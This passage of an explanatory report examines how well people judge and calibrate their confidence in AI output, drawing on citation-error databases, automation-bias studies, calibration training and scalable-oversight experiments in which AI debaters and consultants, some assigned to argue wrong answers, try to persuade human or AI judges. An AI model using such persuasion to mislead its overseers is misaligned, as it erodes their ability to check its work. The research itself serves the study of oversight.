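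The number of cases Charlotin logged fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. In May, *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reported over 1,000 filings with invented citations and described the number as growing year over year. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline, but more careful lawyers could also have caused it, and the counts alone can't separate the two explanations. Garner notes in *Bryan Garner on Words* that no bar survey tracks how carefully lawyers check their citations.

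A British collection has the same limits. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally attributes 18 of its 100 entries to lawyers or law firms and 64 to people without a lawyer. Some entries are only suspected AI errors. Lee warns that the figures don't show how often each group makes mistakes.

Sobel, Liu and Park searched court filings directly rather than relying on judges' complaints. Their abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), describes a search of millions of filings from 2015 to 2025. About 6% of citations were defective every year, with no spike after generative AI arrived. AI could still have invented some citations, because human authors make so many citation errors that a few thousand inventions could easily go unnoticed among them, and the two kinds are hard to tell apart at that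 scale.

If a firm asks a reviewer "How sure are you that this is correct?", the answer could depend on whether the reviewer is judging the citations or the conclusion. In a brief with 30 citations, if each had an independent 6% chance of being defective, the chance that all 30 were sound would be about 16%. A lawyer could reasonably be 16% confident that the citations are perfect and 85% confident that the brief's conclusion is right, because many defective citations still lead the reader to the intended case.

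None of these records can show whether lawyers' confidence is calibrated. The databases omit how confident lawyers were beforehand, the outputs they checked successfully, and errors that no judge or opponent noticed.

Suppose lawyers at two firms were 99% confident in every AI draft they checked last year, and each firm filed three briefs with invented citations. At the firm that checked 300 drafts, 99% were sound, so the lawyers' confidence matched their accuracy. At the firm that checked 30, only 90% were sound, so the lawyers were overconfident by nine points. The database would have three entries for each firm and wouldn't show this difference. Even with a complete count of drafts, measuring overconfidence would require a record of how confident the lawyers were.

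Invented citations are also the easiest errors to find. In Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, researchers tested GPT-5 as a citation checker with access to legal databases and the web. It caught every nonexistent citation but only 84% of the passages that misrepresented what a case said. It also found more than ten citation typos that human authors had missed in briefs written before language models were in use. Hicks describes subtler mistakes in AI-written briefs, such as relying on a decision that a court has since set aside. Another is conceding a point the client didn't need to concede, which only a lawyer who knows the case can catch.

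A citation check that finds no errors should therefore raise a reviewer's confidence in the citations a great deal and in the conclusion much less. The non-compete memo could cite ten real cases, describe them all accurately and still omit the case that lets a court narrow the clause and enforce it.

### Whether expertise helps

The clearest evidence that expertise helps people catch AI errors comes from a study of mammogram reading. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded how suspicious each image looked, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the ten training images but wrong for 12 of the 40 that followed.

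| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to give the correct grade. Even so, they got more than half of those images wrong. A law firm could easily miss a difference like this if its AI tool is right 95% of the time and it judges reviewers by overall accuracy, because its best and worst reviewers will have similar scores.

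The researchers also asked the radiologists to rate how confident they were in their own grades and how accurate the AI seemed overall. Neither rating is an estimate of how likely a particular AI suggestion was to be right. The experiment therefore shows that experts resist bad advice better, but not whether they know when they have been misled by it.

Being sceptical of AI isn't enough to catch its errors. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave doctors chest X-rays with written advice, some of it wrong. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it carried the AI label, while doctors with less expertise in reading X-rays did not. Wrong advice made the diagnoses worse whichever label it had. The radiologists marked down AI advice in general, which doesn't help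 a reviewer tell good advice from bad.

Expertise probably improves discrimination, since a reviewer who recognizes more errors has better grounds for giving wrong outputs lower marks. The same is probably true in law, where an employment specialist may know about the missing case without searching for it. The size of the gain is unclear because most participants in the legal trials were students, and Nielsen and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which law students and judges behaved differently on legal tasks.

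The case that expertise improves calibration is much weaker. None of these trials tested it for AI output, and litigators with more years of practice were no better calibrated when they forecast their own cases. A specialist who catches more errors should be more confident in the memos that pass, but may raise their confidence by more than the extra catches justify. If 80 of every 100 memos are right, as in the earlier example, a generalist who catches 30% of the wrong ones should be about 85% confident in those that pass, and a specialist who catches 60% should be about 91% confident. A specialist who reports 99% confidence is therefore worse calibrated than a generalist who reports 85%, despite catching twice as many errors.

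A fairly cheap trial could test whether specialists' confidence in their reviews of AI work matches their accuracy better than generalists' does. It would give both groups the same AI memos, some with planted errors, and ask each person for the probability that each memo's conclusion is right before revealing any answers. The share of flawed memos would need to be close to that in ordinary work, because reviewers who expect an error in every memo will check more carefully than they usually do.

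## Oversight experiments in which judges are scored

Researchers who study how people might supervise AI systems ask reviewers for the probability that an answer is right and score it against a known result. The trials with specialists lack these data. The researchers call the reviewer a "judge" because he or she decides between answers after hearing from advisers who know more about the question. The two main formats are debate, with an adviser on each side, and consultancy, with only one adviser.

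### How debate and consultancy work

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues on science-fiction stories, each question had one right and one wrong answer, and the judge saw only what the debaters quoted from the story. A debate went as follows:

1. The judge read the question and gave a starting probability for each answer, nearly always close to 50%.
2. Each debater wrote an opening statement for their assigned answer without seeing the other's.
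3. The judge updated the probabilities, asked questions if they wished, and either ended the debate or paid a small charge for another round.
4. In each further round the debaters replied in turn. They could write up to 750 characters, including 250 characters of quotation, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew it was genuine.

In consultancy, the judge questioned a single consultant, whom the researchers had assigned to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. The consultant could write twice as much per round as each debater, so the judge got as much text as in a debate. But no opponent could object if the consultant left out the passage that settled the question.

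In a debate about the non-compete clause, one AI system would argue that it is enforceable and another that it isn't, each quoting statutes and cases. A lawyer who reads a single AI memo is in a position closer to that of a judge in consultancy, except that an ordinary AI tool chooses its own answer instead of being told to defend the wrong one half the time.

### Why the judge gives a probability

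A judge's probability makes a finer-grained reward for training debaters than a bare verdict does. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) describe a case where a judge believes a truthful adviser with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6. If the judge gave only a verdict, both advisers would win, and the truthful one would gain nothing by being honest. If the reward is the natural logarithm of the judge's probability, the truthful adviser's reward is higher by log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29.

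Michael and colleagues scored their debaters in the same way, with base-2 logarithms. A debater who raised the judge's probability for their side from 55% to 90% improved their score from −0.86 to −0.15, although a simple verdict would have counted as a win at either probability. Probabilities also help when an argument is too confusing to settle, because the judge can stay at 50% and give both sides −1 instead of giving one side a full win more or less by luck. Judges have to admit that they are confused for this to work, which is one reason the researchers measured calibration.

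### The first detailed test

The 19 participants, who took turns as judges and debaters, included 12 members of New York University's debate team and six of the researchers. Between February and August 2023 they completed 413 sessions, some with human advisers and some with GPT-4.

Each judge received the logarithmic score, minus 0.05 for each time they continued to another round. At 90% confidence, another round was worth the penalty if it raised the judge's confidence by two percentage points. While entering their probabilities, judges saw a chart of the score they would get if either answer proved right. Leaderboards ranked them by average score, but the researchers paid everyone by the hour, whatever they scored. After each session, the judge learned the right answer.

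With human advisers, judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Their expected calibration error was 0.11 in debates and 0.17 in consultancies. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers added consultancy only in June and the mix of participants changed over the months. After adjustment for differences between judges, the gap in accuracy was barely statistically significant.

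Judges were overconfident at the highest confidence levels in every format. When they were at least 95% confident at the end of a human debate, they were right 88% of the time, four percentage points above their accuracy in human debates overall. When their confidence was below 90%, they tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies.

Danz and colleagues found that showing people their possible payoffs pulled the probabilities they reported towards 50%. The judges here also saw their possible scores, yet gave too many very high probabilities. They were competing for a place on a leaderboard rather than for money, which may have made them less cautious. No group of judges worked without the chart, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

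Flaws in the answer key may explain some of the shortfall in accuracy among judges' most confident answers. After each debate, the debaters rated how correct the official answer was. They called it fully arguable in about 10% of cases and leaned towards calling it wrong in another 3%. Michael and colleagues estimate that an ideal judge would have matched the key in about 92.5% of debates, though the true limit could be higher because people can sometimes guess which answer a question writer had in mind. Judges knew how the questions had been written and that some were faulty, so they had a reason to be less sure of matching the key than of understanding the story.

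### What a constant answer would have scored

An ECE of 0.11 doesn't show whether the judges' changing confidence was worth having. A simple test is to keep each judge's choice of answer but replace their confidence with the same number every time. A judge who gave 84% to the chosen answer in every human debate would have averaged:

0.84 × log₂(0.84) + 0.16 × log₂(0.16) ≈ −0.63

That figure excludes deductions for extra rounds. The judges' actual average, after deductions, was −0.89. Human debates averaged 2.7 rounds, so the deductions account for at most 0.14 of this, which leaves about −0.76. The table shows the same comparison for all four formats.

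| Advisers and format | Accuracy | Actual score | Actual score before charges, at best | Same choices at constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% | −0.89 | −0.76 | −0.63 |
| Human consultancy | 74% | −1.24 | −1.04 | −0.83 |
| AI debate | 78% | −1.20 | −1.01 | −0.76 |
| AI consultancy | 80% | −1.16 | −0.95 | −0.72 |

A judge who reported 50% every time without reading anything would have scored −1, which is better than the judges' score in every row after deductions. In human consultancies, it is better even before deductions. Those judges picked the right answer three times out of four, but their overconfidence lowered their scores by more than their accuracy raised them.

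The constant answer has the advantage of hindsight, since no judge knew in advance that the group would be right 84% of the time. The logarithmic score also penalizes confident wrong answers heavily. Five wrong choices at 99% confidence instead of 84% would be enough to produce the judges' entire shortfall of about 19 points over all 154 human debates. The judges' confidence could therefore have been informative on most questions and far too high on a handful.

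Judges differed a lot in skill. The best two were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. The mistakes also differed by format. In 52% of the wrong consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the wrong debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side. (Several causes could apply to the same mistake.)

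### Differences between judges

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a larger test with human judges and AI advisers, again on science-fiction stories. They recruited 30 people and kept 21, based on how much the recruits agreed with one another and how well they explained their decisions. Each session had three rounds, and judges couldn't stop early. Across 953 judgments in the final test, the judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

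Accuracy and Brier scores varied less from judge to judge in debates than in consultancies. Almost all of the extra variation came from consultancies in which the consultant argued for the wrong answer. Similarly, the mammogram readers' experience mattered mainly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The true variation among judges is probably larger than these results suggest, because choosing judges who agree with one another removes some of it.

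These judges were underconfident in debates, whereas judges in the earlier experiment were overconfident at the top of the scale. One likely reason is that Khan and colleagues' scale stopped at 95%, so a judge who was 99% confident had to report 95%, which hides the most extreme overconfidence. The fixed number of rounds may also have helped by preventing hasty decisions.

The judges' confidence helped separate correct judgments from errors. In debates where judges only read a finished transcript, 65% of judgments were made with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. If overall accuracy was 88%, about 77% of the remaining judgments must have been right. The judges were less than 75% confident in these, which suggests underconfidence. These judgments also contained about two-thirds of the errors, so a firm with similar reviewers could find most of its mistakes by rechecking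 only the judgments made with less than 75% confidence.

Khan and colleagues also added up the confidence that different judges gave each answer and chose the answer with the higher total. With up to six judges, this raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. But few firms would pay six lawyers to check one memo, and lawyers with the same training may share mistakes that a group of judges reading short stories would not.

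The researchers also gave the same transcripts to GPT-4-Turbo. It was consistently overconfident, and sometimes remained more than 98% confident even when swapping the order of the two answers made it reverse its decision. A firm that used these debates to learn how to correct for human judges' confidence couldn't apply the same correction to an AI judge.

### Judges who already had opinions

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested judges on COVID-19, a subject on which people already have opinions. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. The judges rated factual claims as true or false, with a confidence from 0 to 100, before and after three rounds with GPT-4o advisers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block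 viral aerosols less effectively than surgical ones. Experts had determined the correct answers by checking the claims against scientific papers.

Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. The Brier score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy.

Those scores appear to use the squared gap for a single outcome, as in the earlier formula. If they counted both outcomes, they would have to be halved for comparison, and 0.231 would become about 0.12. That would be remarkably good for judges who were wrong 30% of the time and visibly overconfident. On the single-outcome version, a judge who always reports the group's accuracy, b, scores b(1 − b):

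| | Accuracy | Actual Brier score | Constant report | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 63.2% | 0.272 | 0.233 | 0.039 |
| After debate | 70.1% | 0.231 | 0.210 | 0.021 |
| Before consultancy | 61.4% | 0.266 | 0.237 | 0.029 |
| After consultancy | 60.0% | 0.335 | 0.240 | 0.095 |

Here too, the judges would have scored better in every case by reporting a constant confidence. Their Brier scores lost more from poor calibration than they gained from separating right judgments from wrong ones. Debate roughly halved this gap, while consultancy tripled it. After consultancy, the judges scored much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% on every claim. Their accuracy barely changed, so nearly all of the decline came from their confidence.

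The confidence scale causes a small problem. Someone who calls a claim true with 30% confidence should logically have called it false, but may just have meant "I'm not sure." The published rates imply that judges who started at 40% confidence or below were right about half the time, which suggests they were unsure. Treating their ratings as probabilities makes their scores look worse than they should. But fewer than one session in ten began in that range, so the problem can't explain much of the damage from consultancy unless far more judges ended there.

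A more serious problem is that the researchers ran the consultancies first and then invited only 51 of the 68 judges back for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. The debate judges were therefore a selected group with more practice. The two sets of judgments were about equally accurate before the advisers spoke, which is somewhat reassuring, but people chosen for careful engagement may make better use of a debate even if they know no more about viruses.

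Consultancy did the most harm to judges with mainstream beliefs, whose accuracy fell from 63.4% to about 56%. When a consultant argued against their correct answers, these judges kept them only 39.5% of the time. The sceptical judges became more accurate under both debate and consultancy, and debate's advantage for them was small enough to be due to chance. People whose general beliefs about a controversy were right could evidently still be misled by a one-sided argument about a specific claim.

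### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

In all these experiments the researchers decided which side each adviser took. A reviewer at a law firm usually knows which answer the AI favours before checking it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies of that situation, with questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions.

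In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, chatted with GPT-3.5 about them and then revised their probabilities. They ended up 71% accurate, slightly worse than if they had accepted all of the AI's original answers. Half of them had first read AI-written arguments for both sides, a kind of one-round debate. Reading the arguments made no clear difference to overall accuracy, but those who read them did better on questions where the AI was wrong.

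They also had worse Brier scores, 0.376 against 0.329. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to the other group's greater deference. People who confidently accept the answers of a tool that is right 75% of the time can get a respectable score even if they can't spot an error. A firm that chose between the two methods by Brier score alone would have picked the one that was worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

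The second study gave people much more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each. Participants stated a probability, gave a second one after reading GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a final one after researching the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. The list didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it.

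Participants became more confident in the AI's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped them somewhat to tell the two apart. But someone who weighs evidence correctly should, on average, become less confident in a wrong answer after researching it. Suppose a lawyer is 75% confident that a memo is right, and an hour's research finds support for 90% of right memos and 60% of wrong ones. Finding support should raise the lawyer's confidence to about 82%, and finding none should lower it to about 43%. Across many wrong memos, the lawyer's average confidence should fall to about 66%.

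The participants may have treated support for any of the AI's claims as support for its conclusion, which is how Recchia and colleagues interpret the result. A lawyer who confirms a memo's description of each case could similarly become more confident in a mistaken conclusion. Alternatively, some participants may have trusted the AI too little at first and come to trust it more during the research time. That would raise confidence in both right and wrong answers without any bias in how they read the evidence. Confidence in wrong AI answers also rose among the second wave of participants, who earned $15 for each correct answer.

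Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer and were 73% accurate on average. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. Ten people are too few for a reliable comparison, and two others in the group did very badly. But the results suggest that a law firm might learn something by having a lawyer research the question before reading the AI's memo.

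### When the judges are AI models

Several newer experiments replace the human judge with an AI model, which makes them much cheaper to run. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a small OpenAI model to judge answers to 100 grade-school maths problems. They measured how much more an adviser would be rewarded for arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one. This difference was largest in debate. Consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone, apparently because the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate.

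They also criticise consultancy as a standard of comparison. If the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, a better result for debate mostly shows that judges do better when they hear both sides than when they hear only the wrong side in half the cases. Recchia and colleagues used the harder comparison, in which the AI chooses its own answer. They knew of no published test in which human judges did better with another method than with this kind of consultancy from a leading AI model.

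*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) applied the harder comparison to AI judges. A stronger model wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model decided whether it was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, the rate at which the judge accepted wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

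The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two unsuccessful pairings, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge did much less checking of its own after receiving a critique. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement over the first critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the judges gave only verdicts, so the results don't measure calibration. They do suggest a simple variant for human reviewers, in which a second AI system criticises each memo only once. A lawyer who repeats the critic's objections without checking them would be making the same mistake as the judges in the unsuccessful pairings.

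### How much carries over to law

None of the human judges in these experiments took part as a subject specialist, and even the legal questions went mostly to people outside the profession. A lawyer should be harder to mislead about a statute, but might also gain less from a debate. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage in the story experiments shrinks when judges can read the passage themselves. This suggests that part of the advantage comes from the debaters finding evidence, and a lawyer with access to a legal database can already look for missing cases.

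The share of wrong answers also differs between these experiments and real work. Judges in most of the experiments knew that an adviser was as likely to be lying as telling the truth. If an AI tool's memos are right 90% of the time, a lawyer who was equally suspicious of them would be badly underconfident. Practice on debates could therefore teach reviewers a level of confidence that is wrong for their own work, even if it taught them to notice weak arguments.

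Michael and colleagues compare debate with the adversarial system used in American and British courts, which critics say unfairly favours the more skilful or better-funded advocate. Using the same AI model on both sides would remove much of that imbalance, but legal questions would still differ from the experiment's questions about stories. The researchers fixed the right answer to each story question before the debate began, and a well-chosen quotation could often settle it. In a debate about the non-compete clause, one side could quote a decision that struck down a similar clause and the other a decision that narrowed one and enforced the rest, and both quotations could be genuine and relevant. A judge who finished at 50% might be describing the law accurately, but would get the same score as a judge who hadn't understood either argument.

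## Whether training improves reviewers' calibration

Michael and colleagues told their judges the right answer after every session, but the judges were still overconfident when they felt most sure. Calibration training adds many practice questions in a short time, a score, and a comparison of the trainee's confidence with their results. It usually makes people less overconfident on the kind of question they practised. It is much less certain to help a lawyer check an AI memo, because the gains often don't carry over to other tasks and because learning to state confidence doesn't teach anyone to find errors.

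### What the training consists of

In calibration training, the trainee answers questions whose answers the trainer knows, and states the probability of being right each time. The trainer then draws a calibration plot, with stated confidence along the bottom and the share of right answers up the side. A perfectly calibrated person's points all lie on the diagonal. If a lawyer is right on 75% of the answers given with 90% confidence, that point is well below the diagonal, and the lawyer can see which confidence levels to lower. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* gives the example of someone who learns from a few hours of training that they are right only 65% of the time when they feel 80% sure, and can then start reporting 65%.

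Many courses add exercises. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested a three-to-four-hour commercial online course that teaches two. In the "equivalent bet," a trainee who says 80% imagines two games with a $1,000 prize. The trainee wins the first if the answer is right, and the second is a wheel spin with an 80% chance of winning. Trainees who would rather spin the wheel are less than 80% sure, and should lower the number until the games seem equally attractive. In the "premortem," they assume their answer is wrong, explain why, and then reconsider.

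The idea of considering the opposite goes back at least to *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), in which Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people to list reasons for and against each option before choosing. They suspected that people become overconfident by looking for evidence that supports their chosen answer and disregarding the rest.

*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways to improve calibration. The 241 participants predicted from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. One group considered the opposite before stating their confidence, another bet coins on their answers, and the third practised beforehand on 20 profiles with feedback. Considering the opposite and practising with feedback both led to a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than no training, though considering the opposite was the most tiring method. Betting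 made no clear difference. A similar exercise had no effect on the litigators, who did it once, for a case they already knew well.

The untrained group was the worst calibrated of the three, but its members rated their own confidence as more appropriate than members of the other two groups rated theirs. A firm therefore can't find out which reviewers need training by asking them whether their confidence is appropriate.

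### What feedback changes

*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) describes the classic experiment, in which participants completed 11 sessions of 200 questions each and received detailed feedback after every session. Their calibration improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions had the same pattern. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others.

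*Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) reports that the training did not improve discrimination. It also describes a 1992 experiment by Benson and Önkal on forecasting football games, in which feedback on calibration improved calibration but not discrimination, and feedback on discrimination improved neither. It makes sense that feedback on discrimination didn't improve it, because telling people they often fail to pick the winner doesn't teach them how to do so.

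Stone and Opel tested the difference directly with 84 students who knew little about art history. The students looked at slides of artworks and gave the probability that each came from the later of two periods. Some then spent a few minutes going over their calibration plot with a researcher, some heard a half-hour lecture on art history, and some did an unrelated task. All of them then judged new slides. These are the results for the harder slides:

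| | Calibration feedback | Art history lecture | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, before → after | 18.8 → 10.6 points | 17.6 → 18.4 points | 18.8 → 16.8 points |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Correct | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.293 → 0.259 | 0.287 → 0.233 | 0.286 → 0.273 |

The lecture raised accuracy by 14 percentage points, but confidence rose just as much, so the students were as overconfident as before. On the easier slides, the lecture increased overconfidence from 4 points to 11. Feedback reduced overconfidence, but on the harder slides the students who received it still had a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score they could have got by answering 50% every time.

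A law firm that teaches its reviewers about common errors in AI memos should expect them to find more errors, but not to become better calibrated. If it only shows them their calibration plots, it should expect them to become better calibrated, but not to find more errors.

### Forecasters and intelligence analysts

The largest trials of training come from forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, in which five university-based teams competed to predict world events. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) found that training in probability made forecasters more accurate. The training covered common biases, averaging several estimates, and using "reference classes," which means starting from how often similar events have happened. A lawyer reviewing an AI tool's memo on a non-compete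 clause could likewise start from the share of the tool's earlier memos on such clauses that proved right.

*Developing expert political judgment* (2016) followed this training through four years of tournaments. The training took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with no training. Brier scores combine calibration and discrimination, however, and starting from reference classes could improve both. According to Kelly and Mandel, Moore and colleagues (2017) examined calibration itself and found that training with feedback improved it by reducing overconfidence.

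Kelly and Mandel's results give reason to doubt that less confidence is always better. They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts on city populations before and after the commercial course. In one task, the analysts gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true figure. In the other, they judged statements true or false and said how confident they were.

The analysts' ranges were far too narrow, and the course made them wider, which improved calibration. But on the true-or-false questions, the analysts were already underconfident and became more so after the course. Those who improved more on one task didn't tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered confidence and didn't teach analysts to recognize when they were likely to be right. The study had no untrained comparison group, but taking a second test seems unlikely to explain both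 changes by itself.

A reviewer's task is more like the true-or-false questions, where the course did harm. The analysts got 80% of those right before training, and people tend to be underconfident when they are right that often. If a firm's AI tool is usually right, its reviewers may be underconfident too, and a standard course could make them more so. The firm should measure its reviewers' calibration before deciding whether to train them to be more or less confident.

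### Training before working with AI

Ma and colleagues then tested whether calibration feedback changes how people use AI advice. Of 117 people, about half first practised on 20 income predictions with feedback. Everyone then made new predictions, saw an AI's suggestion and its confidence, and gave a final answer. The practice group had a lower expected calibration error before seeing the advice, rejected fewer of the AI's correct suggestions, and got more final answers right. But they were no better at rejecting its wrong suggestions, the skill a firm most needs from a reviewer.

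Some of the benefit may have come from learning about incomes, because the other group went straight to the main task after a few demonstrations.

Cau and Spano (2025) used nearly the same training in *Beyond Awareness* and got a less encouraging result. In their first study, 90.6% of 128 participants were overconfident by more than five percentage points over 20 practice predictions, despite feedback after each one. In the second, 159 people did the practice, saw a summary with a calibration plot, and then made 20 more predictions with or without AI.

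Of the 53 people who worked without AI, 42 were overconfident during practice and 44 afterwards, and the group's accuracy fell from 62% to 60%. In the group that gave an initial answer before seeing the AI's advice, accuracy rose from 63% to 70%, and the number of overconfident people fell from 49 to 25. But these improvements seem to have come from copying the AI, which was right on 75% of the profiles and well calibrated. Participants who had been overconfident in practice gave a wrong final answer on 86% of the profiles that the AI got wrong.

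The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Cau and Spano had no untrained group, so they could only compare people during practice with the same people afterwards. If participants did most of their learning in the first few rounds of feedback, their practice scores already included most of the gain. However, Cau and Spano also describe a trial by Martin and colleagues in which neither learning the right answers nor receiving a score reduced overconfidence.

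All of this training concerned people's confidence in their own answers. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, came closer to review by asking 200 people to judge whether an AI was right. In each of 50 rounds, participants saw a brief animation of coloured dots, then the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence from 0 to 100%. They said whether the AI was correct and immediately learned whether they were right. The numbers of dots were actually equal, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. Its meaning differed between groups:

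| When the AI was usually right | Participants' accuracy, first 10 rounds | Last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Confidence above 75% (overconfident AI) | 55% | 87% |
| Confidence above 25% (underconfident AI) | 62% | 88% |
| Confidence below 50% (reversed) | 42% | 69% |

People quickly learned to adjust for an AI whose confidence was too high or too low. A reversed confidence signal was much harder to learn, and 44% of the people who saw it had not learned it by the end, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

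Learning was easier in the experiment than it would be in legal work. The AI was wrong half the time, so participants saw about 25 errors in 50 rounds. A lawyer who checks 50 memos from a tool that is right 90% of the time would see about five errors, and might not recognize them all. Participants answered only "correct" or "wrong," so the experiment shows that they learned which answers to trust but doesn't show whether they could have assigned an accurate probability to each one.

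Better calibration could be useful even if it is hard to teach. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) asked 732 people to estimate, for each of 160 photographs, the probability that the person shown was over 21. Some participants saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone, and seeing its estimates raised accuracy by an average of 6.9 percentage points.

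Among people of equal ability, those with better-calibrated confidence in their own judgments gained more from the AI. An improvement of one standard deviation in calibration, roughly from average to better than five in six people, added 1.4 points to the gain. People who were poor at the task and knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points. The equivalent in a law firm might be a generalist who knows they are weak in employment law and gives the AI's answers more weight there.

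Caplin and colleagues measured calibration but didn't train it, so their study doesn't show whether someone who became better calibrated through a course would gain as much. Well-calibrated people may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they work, although controlling for scores on a reasoning test hardly changed the estimate.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

A firm could leave its reviewers' habits alone and correct their marks instead. To do this, it compares a reviewer's past marks with the results and fits a curve that turns each stated probability into a more accurate one. A common choice is:

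log(q ÷ (1 − q)) = a + b × log(r ÷ (1 − r))

Here r is the probability the reviewer states, q is the corrected probability, and the logarithms are natural. Changing a moves all the probabilities up or down, and a value of b below 1 pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle. Li and Steyvers use the same formula to model how people mentally adjust an AI's stated confidence.

Reviewer B, from the earlier scoring example, gave 70 memos 95% and 30 memos 50%. Of the first group 90% were right, and of the second about 57%. The values a = 0.27 and b = 0.66 fit both results, and the curve then gives a correction for marks that B hasn't used yet:

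| B states | Corrected |
|---|---|
| 50% | 57% |
| 80% | 76% |
| 95% | 90% |
| 99% | 96% |

Correcting reviewers' stated confidence with a fitted curve takes very little effort and may remove more of the calibration error than training does. In Stone and Opel's experiment, feedback reduced the calibration part of the Brier score on the harder slides from 0.095 to 0.067, a drop of less than a third. A perfectly fitted curve would have reduced it to zero, though a real one would do less well on new slides.

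B's curve is also uncertain because it is based on only 100 memos. The true accuracy of the memos that B marks 95% could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 95%. A firm with little data would do better to start with one curve for all its reviewers and adjust it for each person as results come in.

The curve also goes out of date when the AI tool changes. Suppose a new version is right 95% of the time instead of 80%, and B still doubts the same share of right memos and the same share of wrong ones. About 98% of the memos that B marks 95% will now be right, and 86% of those marked 50%. The old curve would turn those marks into 90% and 57%, which are much too low. If the firm knows the new base rate, it can correct the curve by adding 1.56 to a, the difference between the log-odds of 95% and 80%.

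A correction curve cannot add information about which memos are right. Reviewer A marked every memo 80%, so A's memos will all still have the same mark after any correction. B's AUC also stays at 0.72, because the correction leaves the memos in the same order. The one apparent exception is a reviewer who consistently gives wrong memos higher marks than right ones. Reversing those marks would make them useful, but only because they already contained the information.

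Averaging several reviewers' marks can improve discrimination if each reviewer already has some. Suppose a second reviewer is as good as B but makes unrelated mistakes. Averaging their marks raises AUC from 0.72 to about 0.81, because a memo that both doubt is much more likely to be wrong than one that only one of them doubts. If they always make the same mistakes, AUC stays at 0.72. If each reviewer gives right and wrong memos the same mark on average, combining their marks won't help distinguish them.

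An average can also be too cautious. Suppose the tool is right 80% of the time, and two well-calibrated reviewers each reach 90% confidence after finding separate evidence that a memo is correct. Their combined evidence justifies about 95%, but the average is still 90%. If both relied on the same case, 90% is correct. A firm that averages marks should fit its curve to the averages, because the past accuracy of those averages reflects how much the reviewers' evidence tends to overlap.

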